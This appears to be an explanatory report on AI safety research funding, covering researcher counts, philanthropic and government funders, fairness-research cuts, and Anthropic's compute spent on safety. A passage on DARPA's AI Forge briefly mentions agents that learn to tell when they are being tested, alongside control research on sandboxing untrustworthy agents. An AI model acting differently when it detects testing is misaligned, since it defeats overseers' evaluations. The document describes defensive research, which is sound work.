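Conferences have grown since then. NeurIPS had about 26,400 registrations in 2025, nearly all of them in person, so the estimate of 100,000 machine-learning researchers worldwide may well be too low by now. But not all machine-learning researchers are capability researchers. Conference crowds include students, recruiters, people who apply existing methods to medicine or biology, and safety researchers. The 2022 headcount included people as capability researchers only if they advanced the state of the art. That definition would exclude most people at NeurIPS and give a far lower figure than Todd's.

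Nobody appears to have published a proper count of capability researchers under either definition. The popular ratios of capability researchers to safety researchers therefore compare a guess with an estimate, and are very weak evidence. It is still safe to say that there are far more capability researchers, since both the paper counts and the company figures support this.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening. One reader of the 2025 analysis pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. The reader inferred that capability research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. But the 21% figure is probably too low, for the reason given above, and not all of OpenAI's new employees were researchers. Safety's share of conference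 papers has also risen steeply, which suggests that the gap is narrowing.

Without a reliable number for capability research, some readers compared the field with other large problems. One cited an official estimate of 690,900 full-time equivalents in "green jobs" in the United Kingdom alone in 2023. Most of those people install, build or run things, so the comparison is of little use for counting researchers. The analyst replied that the Apollo programme had needed about 400,000 people, while the law of universal gravitation had needed only Newton. Based on more similar projects, the analyst thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. The reader didn't dispute that this might be enough, but thought having too few people was much worse than having too many.

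## Money from foundations and private donors

Foundations and wealthy individuals fund much of the safety research done outside AI companies. A few of them give most of the money, which makes the totals easier to estimate than the number of researchers. But the totals also include substantial spending on things other than research.

### Who gives, and how much

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in funding in 2024 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). The total rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

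Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it.

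| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M, spent | $351M, spent | over $1 billion, estimated |
| Longview Philanthropy | under $30M, spent | over $60M, spent | about $350M, estimated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | about $35M, spent | $20–40M, pledged |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | about $30M, estimated | $100M, pledged |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10M, spent | about $20M, estimated |
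| OpenAI Foundation | about $2M, spent | close to zero, estimated | over $130M for "AI resilience", pledged |

"Spent" includes grants that a funder has approved but not yet fully paid, and a dash marks a year without a reliable figure. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the table doubles that increase to estimate the full year. A few large gifts could make the true figure very different. Macroscopic's $100 million comes from one of its job advertisements. Coefficient Giving's figures are more reliable. Its public grant lists for 2025 add up to about $400 million, slightly more than the total it reports, probably because one of the lists also covers other catastrophic risks.

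The 2025 column totals about $486 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column totals more than $1.6 billion, but most of that is projected. Both totals probably count some money twice, because funders sometimes give to programmes that make their own grants.

Much of this money isn't for research. Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately, but its AI total includes security and training. Its technical AI safety team gave about $140 million in 2025, or 40% of that total. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres, which require lobbying and policy work at least as much as experiments. Macroscopic supports work on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and whether AI systems have welfare. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, though its wider AI programme does more to accelerate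 capabilities than to make them safe. Of the $486 million, only the $140 million and Schmidt's $10 million are clearly for technical research. Some of the rest must be too, but the totals don't show how much, and there seems to be no published split between interpretability and robustness.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation could change these figures more than any other funder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the foundation announced it would invest at least $1 billion. Readers could take the headline of Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) to mean that about half of this was for safety.

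Taylor, the foundation's chair, writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the $1 billion covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", and that the foundation expects to invest it over the following year, which runs into 2027. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the AI resilience programme, divides it in *Resilience in the age of AI* into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. He writes that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but does not say how much each area would receive. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the billion, but the actual split may be quite different.

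Later announcements show that at least $275 million of the OpenAI Foundation's original $1 billion has gone elsewhere, leaving no more than $725 million for AI resilience, even if the jobs programme gets nothing. The first life sciences grants came to $100 million, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for medical and biological datasets. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* set aside another $50 million of the same billion for community groups, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names the 163 nonprofits that received it. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

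A rough outside projection puts the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at $250 million, but it starts from the $130 million for all four areas of resilience. Model safety alone probably gets much less. Counting the whole billion as AI safety funding would overstate the foundation's contribution at least several-fold.

Its giving before 2026 was modest. It paid out $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment" (controlling AI systems that are more capable than humans). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organisations.

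### How a few donors shape the choice of topics

Coefficient Giving provides 72% of the money, so its preferences strongly affect which work gets funded. If it had cut its AI spending by a quarter in 2025, the field would have lost $88 million, more than SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences gave combined. It also avoids whole categories of projects because of constraints on its own position, so those projects have to compete for the much smaller amount of money from other funders.

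The field depends on a smaller group of donors than the number of funders suggests. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, began in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so researchers have another place to apply but largely the same donors. Established organisations draw on the same group. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters that principally included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. Researchers whose topics don't appeal to these three have few other funders to approach.

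Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all causes. That was about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion it gave in total.

Some gaps in which topics get funded come from a lack of staff time rather than from preference. Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, has written that when his team isn't doing something people wish it would, the likely reason is that nobody has had time to think about it. Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so topics its staff already know well have an advantage. More funders would help only if they hired people with different knowledge.

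### Fairness research and interpretability companies

None of the six funders appears to treat fairness as a priority in its AI safety work. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants pay for local services, arts and journalism rather than research on bias, though they may reach people whom biased systems harm. Its programme on young people funds independent research on present-day effects of AI, which is closer to the concerns of fairness researchers.

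Fairness research has other private supporters, such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which have a long interest in civil rights and have backed work on algorithmic discrimination. Nobody seems to have published a total for this funding, so it could be large or small. Strauss and colleagues found that fairness research is concentrated in universities, so it probably depends more on university salaries and public grants than on AI safety donors. The figures above fit the complaint that private donors who care about AI prefer to fund work on catastrophic risks rather than discrimination, but they can't show that those donors would otherwise have paid for fairness research.

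Interpretability can attract investors as well as donors. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the insides of models, raised $50 million in a single round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. That was more than SFF gave to AI safety in the whole year. Investors hope to get their money back, so Goodfire needs customers, and developers have reasons to pay for a clearer view of their own models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire researchers will work at OpenAI, analysing models during training to help with debugging and alignment. The work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

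Debugging a model during training may well make it more capable too, so not all of this investment counts as funding for safety research. The investment is also a poor guide to funding in the rest of the field. A company can sell a tool that finds faults in a customer's model more easily than a theoretical result that any competitor can read, or evidence that the customer's product treats some groups unfairly. Venture capital could therefore make interpretability as a whole look well funded while work with no obvious buyer still depends on grants.

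### Could the field use much more money?

The most common argument against a large increase in funding is that the field could not absorb the money. At most a few thousand people work on AI safety. If there are 3,000 of them, $3 billion a year comes to $1 million each, and many of them already draw company salaries and need no grants. Funders would soon be paying for projects they would have turned down a year earlier. Some people who make this argument would rather spend the billions on media campaigns and lobbying, since those industries can already handle large budgets. Sums of this size have become plausible, given the OpenAI Foundation's assets and the promise by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth.

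Smaller increases raise the same problem. The 2025 headcount includes roughly 535 technical FTEs outside the large companies. The $150 million that clearly went to technical research that year comes to about $280,000 each, a plausible cost for a researcher with some equipment and support. If funders tripled the sum in one year and the number of researchers grew by a quarter, each researcher would have about $670,000. The extra money would have to go to computing power, higher salaries or weaker projects.

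Many of the fellowships that train researchers accept fewer than 3% of their applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications per round. These rates exaggerate the supply of candidates, since one person can apply to several programmes. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, so they already have the money for some of the applicants they reject. Still, staff who face thousands of applications can't spend long on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. The programmes must be turning away a fair number of people who would have done good work, and funders can pay for better selection.

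Fellowship places are not the main shortage. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete a fellowship in 2026. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but fellowships as a whole are unlikely to add people to the field at that rate. If they did, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in a single year, more than its entire 2025 headcount. MATS is also unusually prestigious, some people take several fellowships in a row, and many graduates of other programmes probably never find a job in the field.

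One reason is a shortage of people to supervise junior researchers. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers, so they hire only beginners who can work with little guidance. He also found that progress in AI was moving demand further towards senior staff, presumably because AI tools now do more of the work that junior researchers used to do. Organisations have similar trouble hiring operations staff, who handle things like budgets and recruitment. A vacancy can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the organisation wants to hire.

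Grantmakers are also scarce. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three investigators for its $140 million, or nearly $47 million each. The OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" in a recruitment notice for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. Hazell says that grantmakers leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the time to assess them. If he is right, good projects are going without money that funders already have, which supports the claim that spending is too low. It would also mean that a new donor who relied on the same few grantmakers would achieve little.

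Some projects have already been vetted and lack only money. The UK's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, a research fund that typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI's contribution in February 2026 took the fund past £27 million. OpenAI said its money would not affect how the fund chose projects, but would let it support more of those it had already vetted. It also mentioned "a large pool of proposals" that experts had reviewed. This is fairly direct evidence that worthwhile alignment research was short of funds, although OpenAI had an obvious reason to present its gift as useful. The evidence concerns millions of pounds, so it does not show that the field could use billions.

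Funders can spend more on computing power without adding staff. If 2,000 fellows across all programmes each got $100,000 worth instead of the $12,000 that MATS provides, the extra cost would be $176 million a year. The benefit would depend on whether the fellows have experiments that need it. Money also can't buy everything that company researchers have. Business Today reports OpenAI's view that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing. Outside researchers do depend on companies for access to unreleased models, however large their grants.

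Higher salaries would be another quick way to spend more and might reduce the shortage of mentors. Senior machine-learning researchers at the leading companies commonly earn between $500,000 and $1 million. Hiring two hundred of them at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, and each could supervise several beginners. But the gain would be much smaller if the recruits came from the companies' safety teams instead of from capability research.

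The main reply to the capacity argument is that money can build capacity. Hazell reports that his team at Coefficient Giving tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, with no apparent drop in the good done per dollar. He is judging his own team's work, and it may take years to find out which grants succeeded. Longview grew from four grantmakers to ten over a similar period, and FAR.AI planned a significant expansion with its $30 million. These cases suggest that capacity mostly limits how fast spending can grow. Experienced researchers take years to train, so a funder who wants to spend ten times as much in five years has to start paying for mentors and managers now.

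The argument also assumes that the money must go to people who already work in AI safety, but most of the 2026 conference papers on safety came from researchers with no visible link to the field's own organisations. The Alignment Project seeks out some of these researchers, and its portfolio includes cryptography, economics and game theory. Specialists in those subjects already have careers, and many have students. They would need time to learn which safety problems matter, and some would probably just relabel their existing work, but a funder could reach them without waiting for the fellowships to train a new generation. Universities also have professors of fairness research who can supervise doctoral students, so a large increase in grants would probably meet fewer obstacles there than in a young field with few senior staff.

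## Government money

Private donors choose causes they already care about, and companies pay for research that helps them sell something. Governments can fund the rest, and many university researchers already depend on them. In the United States, federal support for interpretability and robustness has continued under the Trump administration, mostly for military reasons, while fairness research has lost support.

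### American programmes before 2025

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, funded interpretability research years before chatbots became popular. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help users understand AI systems and decide when to trust them. DARPA paid several teams to combine new machine-learning methods with better ways of presenting explanations. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reports that one team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, got a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million, though the other teams may have received less.

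DARPA's main robustness programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), studied defences against inputs designed to fool a model. It ended in early 2024 after four years, according to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a commercial guide for grant applicants. GARD's researchers released their tools as free software. One tool, Armory, lets people run the same attacks on different defences and compare the results. Researchers still use these tools widely.

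According to the same guide, DARPA's wider "AI Next" campaign, announced in 2018, had more than $2 billion for roughly 50 programmes. That averages about $40 million each, which is probably the best available guess at GARD's funding.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, had smaller programmes in all three fields. In 2024 it gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets researchers examine the internals of large open models they could not run themselves. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, announced in 2023 with Open Philanthropy as a partner, offered $20 million for research on machine-learning systems that have to meet safety requirements. In 2019 NSF and Amazon agreed to provide $10 million each over three years for fairness research. NSF chose the projects without Amazon's involvement.

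| NSF programme | Field | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI, with Amazon | Fairness | 2019 | $20 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Robustness and safety | 2023 | $20 million |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Interpretability | 2024 | $9 million |

The three programmes add up to $49 million, including the private contributions. Federal civilian spending on AI research was roughly $3 billion a year in the middle of the decade. If NSF had spent all the money in a single year, it would have been about 1.6% of that year's total. The programmes ran over several years, so their share in any one year was below 1%.

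That percentage leaves out ordinary research grants, which can matter more than programmes with "safety" or "fairness" in their names. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a $7.5 million Defense Department award that will pay researchers at five universities for five years to combine machine learning with rule-based logical reasoning. They hope the resulting systems will be more reliable and better able to explain their conclusions, but also more efficient and better at making scientific discoveries. DARPA's CLARA programme, which began in February 2026, has similarly mixed aims. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), it looks for ways to combine the checkable proofs of automated reasoning with the speed and flexibility of machine learning. Whether such projects count as safety-relevant or capability research is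 largely subjective, and a few of them could easily add up to more money than the National Deep Inference Fabric receives.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which is mostly about speeding up American AI development but has a short passage on interpretability, control and robustness. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so the model is hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a research programme on the three subjects, led by DARPA together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests advanced models and helps develop standards.

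The resulting programme is AI Forge. In January 2026 its organisers met eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies to agree on research problems. On 1 June DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 replied, according to DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*. The programme then invited proposals, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website for participants, lists no active projects. Since each project lasts 12 months, most results will arrive more than two years after the Action Plan.

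AI Forge has a small budget. A release from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) puts it at $40 million. Newsroom America dates the release to 8 October 2026, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted it as *United States*. The release lists AI Forge among joint projects with NSF but doesn't state how many years the $40 million covers. It also promises $200 million, five times as much, for "programmable cloud laboratories".

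AI Forge's $40 million matches what an average programme in the AI Next campaign received, but it has to cover three fields. It is less than a third of the $140 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, so the whole sum would fund about 26 projects of the maximum size, before administrative costs. At the rough figure of $280,000 per researcher per year used earlier for donor-funded work, it would fund about 140 person-years.

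The administration has much more money for using AI in science than for AI Forge. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies to that effort. AI Forge's $40 million is 0.8% of $5 billion. The Department of War alone plans to put over $1.5 billion into the Genesis Mission in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*, and AI Forge's funding is 2.7% of $1.5 billion.

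The Genesis Mission also pays for supercomputing and for scientific projects that merely use AI, so these figures are not shares of all federal AI research. The $40 million may also understate what AI Forge's researchers will receive. Applicants estimate the computing power and model access they need, but leave cloud computing costs out of their main budgets. For some experiments on large models, the computing could be worth more than the grant. Still, AI Forge would have to be many times larger to look like a major priority beside the Genesis Mission.

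### What AI Forge would pay for

DARPA makes a version of the underfunding claim in *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for applicants. It argues that national security needs AI systems that can operate where mistakes kill people, work faster than humans can supervise, and meet strict certification rules. Solving the problems involved in building them has no immediate commercial payoff, it says, so companies concentrate on other things and leave these problems "underfunded and under-explored".

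This argument is stronger for some of the research than for the rest. A company probably has little commercial reason to prove that an AI agent won't leak information between two levels of military classification. But any company that sells agents would like to know why one failed after a long series of actions, which is one of the interpretability problems. DARPA hopes its grants will make the research less risky and encourage companies to invest in it themselves. If they do, the underfunding was partly a problem of getting started, and a modest public sum could have a large effect, though $40 million will achieve little if companies still don't invest.

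DARPA wants the interpretability projects to produce methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress, not just show that some feature of the input mattered. It also wants to automate the work, since experts can't study every new model by hand. According to the guide, automated explanations may be fluent but false, which would give operators too much confidence, so researchers must find ways to check them continuously.

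One of the original interpretability problems, how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research better than human experts, doesn't fit the label well. Good answers would help people catch errors but also make automated science more useful. A later version of the programme's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, moves this problem to a new fourth area, "AI assurance". If DARPA divides the same $40 million equally, each area's share falls from about $13 million to $10 million.

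NSF describes its robustness aim as AI that keeps its integrity and performance under deliberate attack by "a thinking adversary". The second round of problems includes attackers who adapt to a defence and restoring a system after a successful attack. This aim is broader than GARD's, which was mainly to stop attackers from deceiving the system.

Control research may gain the most because it started with so little. The 2026 count of conference papers found only nine on control since 2019. DARPA uses the term more loosely than that count did. Its control projects include training models to recognise when a task is beyond their ability and ask a human for help, which many researchers would call alignment. They also include building secure "sandboxes", environments that limit what an agent can do. These designs are based on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy, which is the central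 idea of control research. Another project would develop tests that remain informative when an agent has learned to tell that it is being tested. Even $10 million would pay for six projects of the maximum size, enough to make a visible difference to such a small field.

The replies from universities also bear on whether safety research could absorb more money. Nearly 130 institutions want to take part, and if each applied once for the maximum amount, there would be money for only about one in five. But expressing interest takes little effort, and some of these universities may not have anyone able to do the work well. The rules may also leave some capable researchers unused. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and each university can submit only one proposal per round, so a university with five good interpretability groups has to choose between them. DARPA could probably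 find more good projects by relaxing the one-proposal limit, although it would need a larger budget to fund them.

DARPA originally described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Short projects suit a fast-moving subject but are less suited to doctoral students, whose degrees take several years. The $7.5 million Defense Department award averages $1.5 million a year, the same as AI Forge's first cap, but offers five years of support. A university can hire and train people much more easily with a five-year grant.

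The programme asks universities to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so other universities and rival companies can build on the work for free. It therefore fits the public-good argument better than a research contract whose results only the customer can use.

### Testing institutes

CAISI, the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, works with DARPA on AI Forge but has little money of its own. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the salaries leading AI companies pay, that would cover only 10 to 20 senior researchers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could use more resources and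 that it is hard to recruit people who could earn far more in the private sector.

Members of both parties agree with him. A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would require. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Bills of this kind usually only authorise spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately, and the $100 million figure is Obernolte's estimate rather than a costed plan. Still, CAISI is probably short of money, since the president's adviser and senior members of both parties all think it needs more.

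Much of CAISI's work is testing rather than research. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so testers can see what a model can do without them. Such tests can reveal new weaknesses and lead to better methods, but counting all of CAISI's $10 million as safety research would be generous.

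The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Given CAISI's $10 million, this implies nearly $60 million a year, or more if Transformer included some extra funding for CAISI. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so Britain spends more than 40 times as much on its institute relative to GDP. The extra money seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several of their 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

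But money is probably not the whole explanation. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the public never heard about, and a larger budget alone would not make them public. Transformer argues that the centre lacks authority and influence as well as money.

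AISI also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. The project's £27 million is about $36 million at $1.35 to the pound, nearly as much as AI Forge. Some of it comes from companies, including OpenAI, so the British government's own contribution is smaller. Even so, Britain is giving alignment research roughly as much as the United States is giving interpretability, control and robustness together. Canada's government allocated C$50 million over five years to its own AI safety institute in 2024. That averages C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the American CAISI gets, but Canada's economy is less than a tenth as large.

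### Fairness research since 2025

None of AI Forge's research areas is about fairness, and federal policy has turned against much of that field. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). That April, NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, citing DEI and misinformation as examples. It went on to cancel more than a thousand grants across the sciences. Research on algorithmic bias can only have been a small part of this, but it was exposed because proposals on the subject can hardly avoid words such as "bias" and "discrimination".

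NSF's stated reason was that the research it funds should benefit all Americans and not favour some groups at the expense of others. Trump made a related complaint about AI systems in a July 2025 order on government purchases of language models, where he argued that DEI had led developers to sacrifice accuracy. His example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. In its Action Plan, published the same day, the administration asked NIST to remove references to DEI and misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks.

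In March 2025, CAISI, the federal standards centre then called the AI Safety Institute, sent outside researchers a new cooperation agreement. The institute dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Some of the researchers objected that models which discriminate by race, income or other characteristics could now go unchecked. CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with companies to match the Action Plan. Those it announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI focus on national security, according to Edwards.

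The administration has a point about the image generator, which gave wrong answers because its developers wanted more diverse pictures. But its objection applies to one way of correcting a model, and most fairness research also involves measurement. Correcting the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would make it more accurate, which a hospital could want whatever its view on DEI. A test for political bias is also a kind of fairness research, since it looks for unjustified differences in how a model treats groups of people. The new priorities could still support some work on fairness, but they offer little to a researcher who studies racial discrimination.

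Some scientists got their grants back through the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California. A judge in New York refused to make NSF restore grants in a case brought by sixteen states. In August the Supreme Court indicated, in a dispute over health research, that claims for cancelled grant money generally belong in a special court for financial claims against the government. So whether fairness researchers recovered their grants depended partly on where they worked and who had sued on their behalf.

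When a restored grant runs out, its holder also has to apply for a new one under the new priorities. Competition may be harder, because overall federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). These losses matter more for fairness than they would for alignment, because companies publish little on bias and the largest AI safety donors have other priorities. A university fairness group that loses its federal grant therefore has few obvious alternative sources of funding.

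## Compute and spending reported by AI companies

Foundations and governments publish many of their grants, but outsiders have mostly had to guess what AI companies spend on safety research. Two documents from 2026 make this easier to guess for Anthropic, which estimated how much of its research compute goes to safety and disclosed its total compute spending when it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has also released a figure, but it concerns monitoring models, which is mostly not research.

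### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that each AI developer measure how much research AI systems do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic made the last of these measurements on its own compute from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

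Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation, but not fairness, as examples of what counts as safety here. The 6% is a single total, so interpretability could have received most of it or hardly any.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and considers compute an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Someone who spends a month working out how a test could mislead its users costs a month's salary but needs hardly any compute. Training a large model takes huge amounts of compute however few people are involved. Safety's share of compute would therefore probably be low even if every good safety project had all the compute it needed.

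That defence is limited, because researchers design experiments to fit the compute they expect to have. A team that expects little will propose small studies, and its low use of compute then looks like evidence that it never needed more. To find out whether safety researchers are short of compute, one would need to know which projects they dropped or scaled down for lack of it.

The 6% is consistent with Olson's headcount. If half of all employees at the four large companies he counted did research, nearly 7% of those researchers would work on safety. Anthropic's staff may be divided differently, but nothing here suggests that safety's share of its compute is much smaller than safety's share of its researchers.

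A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety work normally uses 6 units of compute, a large training run uses 60, and other capability research uses 34. If the run ends and the company uses its chips to serve customers for a week, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 15%, although the safety team is using no more compute than before. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would make such swings visible.

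For now, outsiders have to take the estimate on trust. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. In a post covered by *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company says compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. But an auditor who has counted every chip still has to decide which jobs were safety research. The auditing standard proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) faces the same problem.

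Anthropic also expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down. If the safety share is one of the figures that would change, the 6% partly reflects competition between companies and not just what the research requires.

### What the 12% describes

News reports of the July measurement also give a figure of 12%, but they disagree about what it means. Mint, Infobae, Business Today and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as safety's share of the compute for "AI-driven" R&D, which Infobae takes to mean R&D guided by AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven R&D made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

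The first reading is very probably right. Four outlets read the figure this way, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if 12% is also a share for safety. Only EconoTimes read it differently, in an article published more than five weeks after the others. But the outlets' agreement doesn't make the estimate itself more reliable, since they all got it from Anthropic.

On this reading, the two percentages put a limit on the amount of AI-driven work. Let *a* be the AI-driven part of R&D compute and *r* safety's share of the rest. Then

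12% × *a* + *r* × (1 − *a*) = 6%.

Safety got 4% of the remaining compute if AI-driven work used a quarter of the total, and none of it if AI-driven work used half. AI-driven work can't have used much more than half, because safety's overall share would then have been above 6%.

One possible reason safety has a larger share of AI-driven work is that large training runs use a great deal of compute for capability but don't count as AI-driven. Leaving them out would raise safety's share of the rest. In that case, the 12% mostly reflects how Anthropic divides its agents' labour, and is more like a headcount than the 6% is.

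According to the newsletter thezvi, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while the whole company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If all the agents did AI R&D and used equal amounts of compute, a 12% share would be 3,600 agents. Headcounts of safety researchers don't include these agents. An agent is not equivalent to a researcher, and Anthropic says that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction in only 26% of its AI R&D work. Still, headcounts will become a worse measure of research effort as agents do more of the work in both capability and safety research.

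### Compute spending in the prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes its finances. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses Anthropic's S-1 to compare the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
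| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. It calculated the most that free access could have cost, then subtracted that and the cost of serving customers from Anthropic's total compute spending. This left $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total.

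The prospectus has no separate line for safety research. Anthropic shares one pool of compute across all kinds of work and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Outsiders can estimate the dollar amount only by combining the prospectus with the July measurement. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for the half-year.

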